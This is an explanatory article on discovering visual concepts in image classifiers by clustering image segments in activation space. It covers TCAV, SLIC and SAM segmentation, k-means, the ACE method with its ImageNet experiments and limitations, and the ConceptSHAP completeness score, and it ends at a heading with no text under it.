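# Clustering image segments in activation space to discover visual concepts

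## Concepts, segments and activation space

Concept discovery by clustering is a way of explaining image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". A concept is a visual pattern that many images share, such as a wheel or black and white stripes. These methods cut images into pieces, pass each piece through the classifier, and treat a cluster of pieces with similar internal responses as a candidate concept. Nobody has to name the concept or label examples beforehand. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods that link concepts to the inside of a network, and traces this unsupervised branch to Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a 2019 method.

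The approach works only if segments that lie close together in the network's activation space look alike to a person, and if there is some way to measure how much a cluster matters to the classifier's decisions. Both conditions rest on research that predates ACE.

### From an image to a point

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image in layers. The first layer slides a set of small filters across the pixels. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over those grids, and so on, until the last layers turn the result into one score per class. The numbers a layer produces are its activations.

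Early layers respond mainly to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by training a simple classifier at each layer to recognise a concept from that layer's activations. Colours were easy to recognise throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. The choice of layer therefore affects which kinds of concept a method is likely to find.

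A layer with 512 filters, each producing an 8 × 8 grid, outputs 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers for every image. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space. Some methods first average each filter's grid to a single value, which leaves 512 numbers and discards most of the information about where a pattern was in the image. Using all 32,768 numbers keeps that information, so two images of the same object in different corners may be some distance apart.

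### Distance as a stand-in for visual similarity

The evidence that nearby points look alike comes largely from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They collected 484,000 human judgments on image patches of 64 × 64 pixels. In the main test, a person saw an original patch and two distorted versions of it (blurred, shifted, recoloured or compressed, for example) and chose the version closer to the original. They then made the same choice using a network's activations. They rescaled the activations at each position to a common length, took the squared differences between the original and each distorted version, and averaged over positions and layers.

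Three networks trained to classify photographs agreed with the human choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% to 63.8% for older measures that compare pixels or simple image statistics. The gap should be judged against a narrow range, because guessing gives 50% and people agree with one another only 73.9% of the time. Untrained networks with random weights did little better than the older measures, so the agreement depends on training, not just on the networks' layered structure.

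This supports a narrower claim than clustering needs. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing the judgments, and every comparison was between versions of the same patch. Their data do not settle whether a bicycle wheel and a car wheel from two different photographs should lie close together. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ACE, cites the result as grounds for using straight-line (Euclidean) distance in a late layer. It acknowledges that the method is only as good as the network's measure of similarity.

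A more accurate classifier does not necessarily measure similarity better. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) tested 722 networks on the same human judgments. (ImageNet is the large collection of labelled photographs on which most of these classifiers train.) Agreement with people rose with accuracy up to a moderate level and then fell. One network with 52.0% accuracy scored 68.5, and another with 66.3% accuracy scored 67.2. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that networks capture the similarities people see among closely related things but lack the broader organisation of human categories, such as the division between living and non-living. Tight clusters of near-identical segments are therefore more likely to match human judgments than loose clusters that would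 have to represent a general idea.

Whether two segments are close together in activation space also depends on which features the network learned to use, so segments that are neighbours in one model may be far apart in another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much performance dropped. Models for everyday photographs relied mostly on shape, while medical models relied more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

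### Heatmaps and concepts

The more common way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the pixels of one picture by their influence on the result. This explanation is local, meaning that it holds only for that picture. If the ears of one cat are highlighted, a person still has to inspect many more cats before concluding that ears matter to the class. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Explainability* that a heatmap also shows where the important region is but not what about it was important. A highlighted patch on a zebra's flank could reflect the stripes, the contrast or the outline of the body.

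Kim and colleagues tested how well people read such maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each image, and varied how often the word matched the picture. They then tested the networks on images without the word to learn whether each network relied on the picture or the word. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the word were. They got the right answer 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two heatmap methods and an artificial task, so the result may not apply to heatmaps in general. It does show why a statement about the whole class, such as "stripes raise the zebra score", is appealing.

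### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

The same paper offers Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) as a way to make such statements. The analyst collects a set of images that show a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. Both sets pass through the network up to a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. Moving an image's activations along the CAV makes them more like that layer's activations for striped objects.

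The next step is to measure whether such a move raises the class score. For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$, let $h_k$ be the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class $k$. Its gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the score changes as each activation increases. The sensitivity of the image to concept $C$, with CAV $v_C$, is

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

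$$\text{TCAV}_C = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } S_C(x) > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations and there are five zebra images. The table gives an invented gradient for each image and the sensitivities for two slightly different CAVs.

| Zebra image | Gradient | Sensitivity, CAV (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity, CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
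| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

For image 1 and the first CAV, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity, so image 2, with a sensitivity of 0.2, counts as much as image 1. A high TCAV score means that most images of the class have a positive sensitivity to the concept, but it doesn't measure how large those sensitivities are.

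Any two sets of images will yield a CAV, including two random sets that have nothing in common. With random sets, the choice of which to treat as the concept is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses the direction of the CAV and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, so over many random pairs the scores average 0.5. A single random CAV can still score far from 0.5, particularly when the gradients of a class all point roughly the same way, so one high score proves little. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. They discard concepts that fail the test, such as "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer of a network.

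The table also shows why repetition matters for genuine concepts. A small turn of the CAV flipped image 2 and lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.6. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off no matter how many random images they added, which they attribute to borderline images whose sensitivity is close to zero. For stable scores, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the results.

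Even a stable CAV may not represent only the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues show that a CAV can mix several related concepts, can depend on where in the picture the concept appears, and can have different effects in different layers. Kim and colleagues had already seen such mixing when they sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" concept and the top three were pinstripes. A CAV captures whatever separates its examples from the random images, including when the examples are segments that an algorithm has cut out and grouped.

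### The gap that clustering was meant to fill

TCAV tests concepts that somebody has already thought of. To find out whether arms matter to the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each candidate concept from an image search engine, and found that arms were more important than the alternatives. But there was already reason to suspect arms, since earlier work had produced a synthetic picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached. Without such a clue, an analyst might never have run the test.

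Ghorbani and colleagues argued for ACE by pointing to the limits of hand-picked concepts. There are endless concepts one could test, collecting examples takes effort, and people tend to propose the concepts they would use themselves. Their tests could therefore miss a classifier's reliance on something unexpected, such as a feature of the background. Kim and colleagues had already raised the possibility of identifying concepts automatically at the end of their paper. ACE keeps the TCAV score but replaces the hand-picked examples with clusters of image segments (connected regions of any shape).

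### Two ways to cut an image

Most of the earlier methods cut images into superpixels, small segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) introduced the usual algorithm, SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which is fast and follows visible edges closely. SLIC describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. The user chooses roughly how many superpixels to produce. For 100 superpixels in an image of 300 × 300 pixels, the algorithm places 100 starting centres on a grid with a spacing $S$ of 30 pixels. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats both steps, usually about ten times. To save time, it compares each centre only with the pixels in a window around it, which in this example is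 60 × 60 pixels. A final step attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel.

"Nearest" combines the colour distance $d_c$ and the distance in the image $d_s$:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

The setting $m$ controls how compact the superpixels are. With $S = 30$ and $m = 10$, a distance of 15 pixels counts as much as a colour difference of 5 units. At $m = 40$ it counts as much as 20 units, and the superpixels become rounder and follow edges less closely. *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation* (Barcelos, Belém and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off between regular shape and fit to object borders as common to superpixel methods. SLIC has no information about objects, so a white van against a white wall may share a superpixel with the wall, and a wheel may be split into a dark tyre and a bright hub. Segmenting the same image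 several times, with fewer and more superpixels, partly solves this problem.

Several recent methods instead use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, designed it to respond to a prompt such as a clicked point. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or its wearer, so SAM returns up to three outlines, or masks, for each point, typically a whole object, a part and a smaller part. To segment a complete image without a user, the system prompts SAM with a 32 × 32 grid of points, which gives up to 3,072 candidate masks. It keeps the masks that have high estimated quality and whose outlines barely change when the threshold for including a pixel shifts, then removes duplicates. In the dataset the team released, an average of about 100 masks per image remained.

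Unlike superpixels, which tile the whole image, SAM masks can overlap, nest and leave parts of the image uncovered. Much of SAM's early training data came from annotators whose instructions suggested outlining objects they could name or describe, so a method that uses SAM needs no concept labels but does inherit a human sense of what an object is. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a newer version, finds every instance of a concept given as a short phrase or an example, which is useful once somebody knows what to look for.

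### Grouping points with k-means

Once each segment is a point in activation space, a clustering algorithm groups the points. The simplest common choice is k-means, which divides points into a preset number of clusters, k. SLIC, an adaptation of k-means, uses the same assign-and-average loop.

Suppose six segments have activations of two numbers each: A (1, 1), B (3, 1), C (1, 4), D (8, 7), E (9, 9) and F (10, 8). With k = 2, the algorithm starts with A and B as centres, a poor choice. C is closer to A, while D, E and F are closer to B, so the first clusters are {A, C} and {B, D, E, F}. Their averages, (1, 2.5) and (7.5, 6.25), become the new centres. B is now much nearer to the first centre, so it joins the first cluster. The centres move again, to about (1.7, 2) and (9, 8). No point changes cluster this time, so the algorithm stops with {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}.

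If we add a stray segment G at (2, 10), k-means must still assign it to a cluster, even though it resembles no other segment. G joins D, E and F because their centre is slightly closer, and this moves the centre to (7.25, 8.5). Methods based on k-means therefore often discard the points farthest from their centre. If k is too small, k-means merges distinct patterns, and if k is too large, it splits one pattern into several clusters that a reader may mistake for separate concepts.

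### Four steps

ACE and the methods that followed it can be described as variations on four steps.

1. Cutting. The method divides images into segments, with SLIC, SAM or some other tool. A pattern that the cut splits up or merges with its surroundings is hard to recover later.
2. Embedding. The network turns each segment into a point in activation space. Because a network expects a rectangular image of fixed size, the method usually has to enlarge the segment and surround it with a flat colour, the filler. Both changes can affect the activations.
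3. Grouping. A clustering algorithm collects nearby points into candidate concepts. The shared property may be an object part, but it may also be a surface pattern or colour (a texture cluster) or surroundings such as sky or asphalt (a background cluster).
4. Scoring. The method estimates how much each candidate matters to the classifier, with the TCAV score or another measure. A coherent cluster can have no influence on the class at all, and a high score does not establish that people would recognise the cluster as one concept.

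## ACE on ImageNet: the original method

Ghorbani, Wexler, Zou and Kim wanted the concepts that ACE returns to be meaningful, coherent and important. A concept is meaningful if each example makes sense on its own (a segment showing a wheel does, but a single pixel does not) and different people interpret it in similar ways. It is coherent if its examples look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts. It is important if it must be present for the network to recognise the class.

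These definitions are imprecise. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, pointed out that cars are clearly a meaningful concept although two cars can look very different. The reviewer also could not tell whether a zebra's stripes would count as a high-level concept or only as a texture. The meta-review called the aims "somewhat vague". In practice, the algorithm's settings and the tests that followed determined what the aims meant.

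### One class from start to finish

Ghorbani, Kim and Wexler (2019) give the settings in detail in *Automating interpretability*, an earlier version of the ACE paper that called the method DTCAV. They applied it to Inception-V3, a CNN trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ran it separately on 100 of those classes, picked at random. The class "basketball" is a convenient example.

ACE starts with 50 training images of the class and uses SLIC to cut each one three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. This yields up to 145 segments per image and 7,250 for the class. A coarse cut might capture a player's whole shirt, while a fine cut might capture a single number on it. Some segments are almost identical in two of the cuts, so ACE measures their overlap (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) and drops the duplicates.

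**Embedding.** ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size and fills the rest with grey (value 117), which corresponds to zero in the network's input. A superpixel from the finest segmentation covers about 1/80 of the picture and is roughly a ninth as wide, so ACE magnifies it about nine times. This lets ACE match the same thing at different sizes. For example, it put two car windows in one cluster although one was twice as big as the other. But rescaling and filling also add noise, which *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) set out to avoid.

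The enlarged segments pass through the network up to a late layer, mixed_8. The published paper describes this layer as a compromise between matching textures and matching objects.

k-means divides the points into 25 clusters, which would average 290 segments each if all 7,250 were present. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, which leaves at most 1,000 segments (25 × 40), or about 14% of the original pool. Users therefore see only the most typical members of each cluster.

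Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that do not need a preset number of clusters. Affinity propagation, which chooses representative points by passing messages between points, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters and needed another round of clustering to merge them. DBSCAN builds clusters from dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned, which might suit a pool with many stray segments. The researchers report that k-means followed by trimming gave the best results, but they give no measurements to support this and no specific objection to DBSCAN.

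A cluster might come from one or two odd photographs and have little to do with the class, so ACE filters the clusters. It keeps only those that satisfy at least one of three rules about how many segments a cluster contains and how many of the 50 images those segments come from.

| Images in which the cluster appears | Segments required | Example from the basketball class |
|---|---|---|
| More than half (at least 26) | No minimum | The ball, which is in nearly every picture but usually only once |
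| A quarter to a half (13 to 25) | More than 40 | Hands, which are absent from many pictures but common in the rest |
| More than a tenth (at least 6) | More than 80 | The crowd, which is in few pictures but fills a large area and splits into many segments |

The size requirements make sense only if they apply to clusters before trimming. Trimmed clusters have at most 40 members, so none could pass the rule for hands or the rule for crowds. For untrimmed clusters the requirements are lenient, since 80 segments is far below the possible average of 290. The rules mainly remove clusters that come from a handful of images. A background that recurs across the class, such as a wooden floor, passes easily.

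ACE scores each remaining cluster with TCAV, using the cluster's segments as the concept examples and a fresh set of basketball images to compute the score. It flags concepts that fail TCAV's statistical test and ranks the concepts by score. Ghorbani and colleagues note that other measures could replace TCAV here, such as the average heatmap value over each segment's pixels.

For each class, ACE outputs a ranked list of concepts, each with a set of image segments and a score. ACE does not name the concepts, so a person has to look at the segments and decide what they show, such as a jersey.

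### Police vans, basketball jerseys and carousels

For the class "police van", the lettering on the vehicle scored highly, while the asphalt underneath had little or no association with the class. This shows why ACE needs a separate scoring step. Asphalt looks consistent and appears in many pictures of vans, so it forms a good cluster and passes the frequency rules. Only the TCAV score indicates that the network makes little use of it.

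The basketball results were less reassuring, because players' jerseys and the wooden floor both ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues describe this as an undesirable correlation. The network may have learned it because ImageNet's photographs of basketballs often show games. Someone using this classifier to find basketballs might instead get pictures of volleyball players in similar jerseys.

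If jerseys outrank the ball, the jersey direction raised the class score in more of the images, but not necessarily by a larger amount. The network might still recognise a ball on a plain background. The ball was also at a disadvantage in the earlier steps because it usually appears only once per picture. Its cluster is therefore small, and its CAV may have had fewer clean examples to learn from than the jersey CAV.

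A similar doubt applies to the European gallinule, a water bird. The grass in the background scored 0.73, while parts of the bird scored only 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 average for random directions. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the classifier may be unreliable for this bird and that training pictures with more varied backgrounds might help. Elsewhere in the paper, they remark that the class could have benefited from a segment showing the entire bird. The low score may therefore come partly from how SLIC cut the pictures, rather than from the network ignoring the bird.

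For the class "carousel", ACE returned the lights, the poles and the seats (the horses) as separate concepts, and the lights were more indicative of the class than the horses. A person choosing concepts for TCAV would probably have started with the horses, so this is the kind of finding automatic discovery was meant to produce. The segmentation may again have affected the result, because small bright lights stand out from their surroundings and make clean superpixels, whereas SLIC may split a painted horse by colour.

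### Tests with people

To check whether the clusters were coherent, Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people an intruder test, which other researchers had used to evaluate topics discovered automatically in text. Each question showed six images, and the participant had to pick the one conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used randomly chosen ACE concepts, and fifteen used concepts from Broden, a dataset of image regions labelled by hand. Participants also answered four practice questions, which did not count.

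Participants found the intruder in 99% of the ACE questions (14.9 out of 15 on average) and 97% of the hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15). Guessing would give 17%. The result shows that the most typical segments in an ACE cluster look like the same thing to most people. The difference of 0.3 questions is not evidence that ACE's concepts are more coherent than the hand-labelled ones, because both scores are so close to the maximum. ACE also had an advantage, because trimming had already removed the less typical segments from each cluster.

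The published paper adds a test of meaningfulness. Participants saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The test is easy to pass because random segments rarely have anything in common.

Participants then described the chosen set in one word, which was harder. On average, 56% gave the most frequent word for that set, and 77% gave one of the two most frequent. Any two participants gave the same answer for an average of 5.8 of the 15 sets. Some of the variation was in the level of description, so the answers for one set might include "wheel", "bike" and "motorbike". A developer who reads "wheel" and one who reads "motorbike" would draw different conclusions about what the network responds to, even though both would call the cluster coherent.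 ACE also did poorly in the later user study in *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery*, which is another reason not to rely too much on the 99%.

### Adding and deleting concepts

A concept that people recognise may still be irrelevant to the network, so Ghorbani and colleagues tested the ranking separately, using concept insertion and deletion tests adapted from earlier ones for heatmaps. They cut new test images into segments as before and assigned each segment to the nearest concept in activation space. For insertion, they added the segments to a picture one concept at a time and tracked how often the network recognised the class. For deletion, they removed the segments from the full picture one concept at a time. They ran both tests with the highest TCAV scores first, with the lowest first, and in random order.

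In the earlier version of the paper, Ghorbani and colleagues report that the network reached 90% of its original accuracy with only the five highest-ranked concepts in place, and only 20% with the five lowest-ranked. Deleting the top five removed about 70% of the original accuracy, while deleting the bottom five made little difference. Using concepts in random order gave results in between. In the published version, both figures for the top five are about 80%.

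The useful comparison is with the random order, because deleting any large part of a picture is likely to do some damage. It is evidence that concepts with high TCAV scores tend to matter more overall, but weaker evidence about any single concept. Five concepts out of at most 25 can cover a large part of the picture, particularly when the segments come from three overlapping cuts. A concept that covers most of the object would do well in this test almost regardless of what the network had learned about it. The test also assigns every segment to some concept, including segments that do not closely resemble any of them.

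### Stitching segments together

The insertion test leaves each segment in its original place, so the network can still use the arrangement of the parts. In a further experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues removed that information by scattering randomly chosen segments from a class's most important concepts over a blank image, which the network then classified. They made 100 such images for each setting and chose the number of concepts that gave the highest success rate for the class.

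On average, the network assigned 39.6% of the stitched images to the right class. Chance is 0.1%, since there are 1,000 classes. (The paper gives 0.001%, apparently from adding a percent sign to the fraction 0.001.) The network correctly classified about 1% of images stitched from the lowest-ranked concepts, so the result depends on which concepts are used. The 39.6% is something of a best case, because the number of concepts could be chosen freely for each class.

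Success rates also varied widely across the 100 classes. About half were above 40%, and those averaged over 70%, which leaves an average of roughly 9% or less for the other half. The rate exceeded 80% for zebra, leopard and drilling platform, and was close to zero for police van, bullet train and jinrikisha (a rickshaw pulled by a person).

The lettering on police vans has a high TCAV score, which means that more of it tends to raise the class score when the rest of the van is present, but scattered pieces of a van are not enough to produce the classification.

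### Texture clusters

Many of the classes that the network still recognized from stitched segments have a distinctive surface, such as zebra skin, a basketball jersey, or the pattern of a lionfish or king snake. Clusters of such segments are texture clusters, and other examples in the ACE papers include a plain blue and the grain of asphalt.

How ACE prepares its segments favours texture clusters. SLIC groups nearby pixels of similar colour, so a superpixel often lies entirely within one surface. Enlarging it ninefold then fills much of the frame with that surface and leaves out the object's outline. A high proportion of texture clusters could therefore be due to the segmentation as much as to the network.

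Texture clusters can still be informative. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes earlier research on how networks associate textures with classes. Some associations were predictable, such as a waffle pattern with "waffle iron", but others, such as polka dots with "shower curtain", were unexpected and could point to a bias in the training images. A texture cluster with a high TCAV score might help a developer find the same sort of problem.

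### Evidence on texture and shape

The stitching result fits a finding from a few months earlier. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 31.2% for GoogLeNet, an older relative of Inception-V3, and 22.1% for ResNet-50, another common network.

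The same paper reports results for BagNets, networks that combine evidence only from small patches and so cannot use long-range spatial relationships. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet included the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted network. Local detail therefore carries a lot of information about ImageNet classes, and training on them encourages a network to use it.

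Together with this evidence, the stitching test gives good reason to think that Inception-V3 can recognize many classes without the overall layout of the object. But for several reasons, it does not show that the network relies on texture *instead of* shape.

Stitched segments can contain shapes. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. They point out that one bottle is not a texture by this definition, but many bottles side by side are. A blank page covered with carousel horses would also count as a texture, although each horse has a recognisable outline. If the network classified that page correctly, it could be responding to the painted surface or to the shape of the horses' heads, and the stitching test does not separate the two.

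This matters because these networks may depend most on local shape. Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 83% of its accuracy with a 3 × 3 grid, which disrupts the overall shape but leaves many parts intact. It kept 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts, and 80% when they smoothed away the texture instead. A segment from ACE's coarsest cut is about a quarter as wide as the picture, between the widths of the two grids' pieces (a third and a sixth). Stitched images could therefore retain a fair amount of the local shape that the finer shuffle destroys.

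In response to these numbers, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a larger drop in accuracy may only mean that one kind of distortion does more damage than another. They estimated the damage by calculating how much harder each distortion made it to tell the classes apart, using a fixed set of image measurements that do not depend on any of the tested networks. Then they compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested, including the Inception-V3 network used in the ACE experiments, lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests a stronger reliance on texture.

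Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people and networks often fail to recognise what pictures with conflicting shape and texture are meant to show. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose among all the classes, their first answer matched the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. A preference calculated only from answers that match the shape or the texture therefore leaves out most of the networks' responses. It also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

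The wider question is still open, and the answer seems to depend on how researchers remove or combine the two cues. Jiang and colleagues' comparison is the most directly relevant to ACE because they include the same architecture and try to correct for unequal damage. But they limit their conclusion to the distortions, networks and images they used, and warping a picture does not remove shape cleanly.

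The features that are enough for a classification may also differ from those the network normally uses. When an image shows only zebra stripes on a blank background, nothing competes with the stripes, and the network must assign the image to one of its 1,000 classes. In an ordinary photograph, it may also use the outline of the legs and head. The stitching test includes no images that have the outline without the stripes, so it cannot measure how much the outline contributes.

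The failures are ambiguous too. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that classes such as police van need more structure, which is plausible because a van's parts have a fixed arrangement. But SLIC may have failed to isolate the parts that matter, or the scattered pieces may have looked more like another vehicle. Any of these would produce a near-zero success rate, and only the first would indicate that the network relies on global shape.

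### Incoherent and duplicate concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues report that some clusters made little sense to people. They considered such clusters rare and suggested that the method may have grouped the segments badly, or that the network may represent them as similar in a way that people do not perceive. In the second case, the cluster would describe the network correctly but be useless as an explanation.

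They reply that no incoherent concept ranked among the top five in any of the 100 classes. A plausible reason is that if the segments in a cluster have little in common, the resulting CAV should behave much like a random one, so its scores would tend towards 0.5 and the statistical test should often reject it. Still, the reply covers only the top of each list, for one network and one dataset of everyday photographs, so it is less reassuring to a user who wants to check the whole list for unexpected influences. The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the aims raised a related concern that segmentation tools can extract garbage, which would make the concepts useless for debugging a model. The reviewer asked for the paper to present ACE as an aid to human experts, not a replacement.

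The other failure was duplication. In one class, ACE returned three concepts that all showed the surface of the ocean, one wavy, one calm and one shiny. All three had similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether a better method would merge them. With the number of clusters preset to 25, k-means may have split one broad pattern into three.

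Duplicate concepts can make a ranked list misleading. If three of the top five concepts are ocean, the list contains three distinct patterns rather than five, and other concepts that influence the class rank lower. Duplicates also complicate deletion, because removing the wavy ocean may have little effect while the calm and shiny ocean are still in the picture. A concept that the network depends on could then appear unnecessary. TCAV scores each concept separately, without accounting for overlap.

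Because ACE builds concepts from image segments, it can only find those that a connected group of pixels can show, which excludes more abstract ones. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same three segmentation resolutions for all 100 classes, but they suggest adjusting the number of superpixels to the class, because a natural landscape may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

### How later users changed the settings

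Results published under the name ACE often come from a different configuration than the original paper's. Even the example command in *ACE*, the guide to the code released by Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), runs GoogLeNet instead of the paper's Inception-V3 and uses a middle layer, mixed4c, instead of the late layer mixed_8. It also trains each concept's CAVs against 40 sets of random images, and the guide recommends more than 20.

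*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool for people without a background in AI. It uses the same network and layer, the same 50 images and the same three SLIC cuts, but 10 clusters instead of 25, and 20 CAVs per concept. This produced 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes, or about 8.5 per class. To make the collection manageable, the researchers then clustered the concepts themselves, so that snowy backgrounds from the husky and wolf pictures could be grouped together.

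Others changed the scoring step. *FastCAV* (2025) computes CAVs faster and reports that its method is suitable for concept discovery with ACE. Jain (2023), in *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)*, omits the TCAV scores and treats all clusters as equally important, because the aim is to train a new network on the discovered concepts and there is no finished network to test yet. On photographs of birds, the new network was less accurate than an ordinary one, which Jain attributes partly to clusters of forest and sea. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) keeps SLIC, Inception-V3, k-means and TCAV but applies them to pictures of diseased plants.

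## ConceptSHAP: measuring whether a set of concepts is complete

ACE scores each concept separately, so its list can have three kinds of ocean near the top and still omit much of what the network responds to. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) raised this as a general objection to TCAV and ACE: ten concepts with high TCAV scores may together explain little of the network's behaviour. The paper also objected to relying on the gradient, which describes the effect of a slight change in one concept. If a concept matters only in combination with others, its TCAV score may not reflect this.

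They instead measure the set as a whole. They reduce each image to a list of how strongly each concept appears in each part of it, rebuild the network's activations from that list, and check how often the network still classifies the image correctly. ACE's insertion test had a similar aim, but it put pixels back into the image, while this test gives the network only the concept information. ConceptSHAP then divides the resulting score among the concepts.

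### The concept score

Yeh and colleagues use the grid that a convolutional layer already produces instead of cutting segments out of the image. In VGG-16, a common CNN, the last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 positions with 512 numbers at each. Each position responds to a patch of about 164 × 164 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and its 512 numbers serve as that patch's activations. This avoids the enlargement and grey filler that ACE needs. But the patches overlap heavily and each covers about half of the image, so a patch that matches a "head" concept also shows much besides the head.

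A concept is a direction in activation space, represented by a vector $c_j$ of length 1. The activations $\phi(x_t)$ of a patch $x_t$ are also rescaled to length 1, so the dot product $\phi(x_t) \cdot c_j$ is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction as the concept. Low values mean only that the patch does not resemble the concept, so Yeh and colleagues set every value below a threshold $\beta$ to zero. They then rescale each patch's values into a vector of length 1.

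Suppose there are three concepts, $\beta$ is 0.2, and a patch has dot products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The third value becomes zero, and dividing the others by $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.67$ gives (0.89, 0.45, 0). The image's concept score, $v_c(x)$, contains these numbers for all its patches. With 49 patches and ten concepts, that is 490 numbers, compared with 25,088 in the original layer.

### The completeness score

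The completeness score measures how much of the network's accuracy survives this reduction:

$$\eta_f(c_1,\dots,c_m)=\frac{\sup_g P\left[y=\arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}\big(g(v_c(x))\big)\right]-a_r}{P\left[y=\arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right]-a_r}$$

In the denominator, $f$ is the full network and $y$ is the true label of a validation image (one kept out of training). $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score, so the probability is the network's accuracy. Subtracting $a_r$, the accuracy of random guessing, gives concepts with no useful information a score of zero.

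In the numerator, the mapping $g$ turns the concept scores back into a full set of activations, which the later part of the network, $h$, then classifies. The symbol $\sup_g$ stands for the best accuracy that any such mapping could reach. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units as $g$ and leave $h$ unchanged. Training a new classifier in place of $h$ would take more computation, and the result would depend less on the network under study.

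A network might have 90% accuracy on 50 equally common classes, where guessing gives 2%. If the best $g$ leads to 75% accuracy, the completeness score is (75 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 0.83.

The score also works for concepts that people have chosen. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users who get a low score should label further concepts that might matter to the model. If concepts that make no sense to people get a high score, Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may base its decisions on patterns that are hard to explain.

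### Why all but one can score zero

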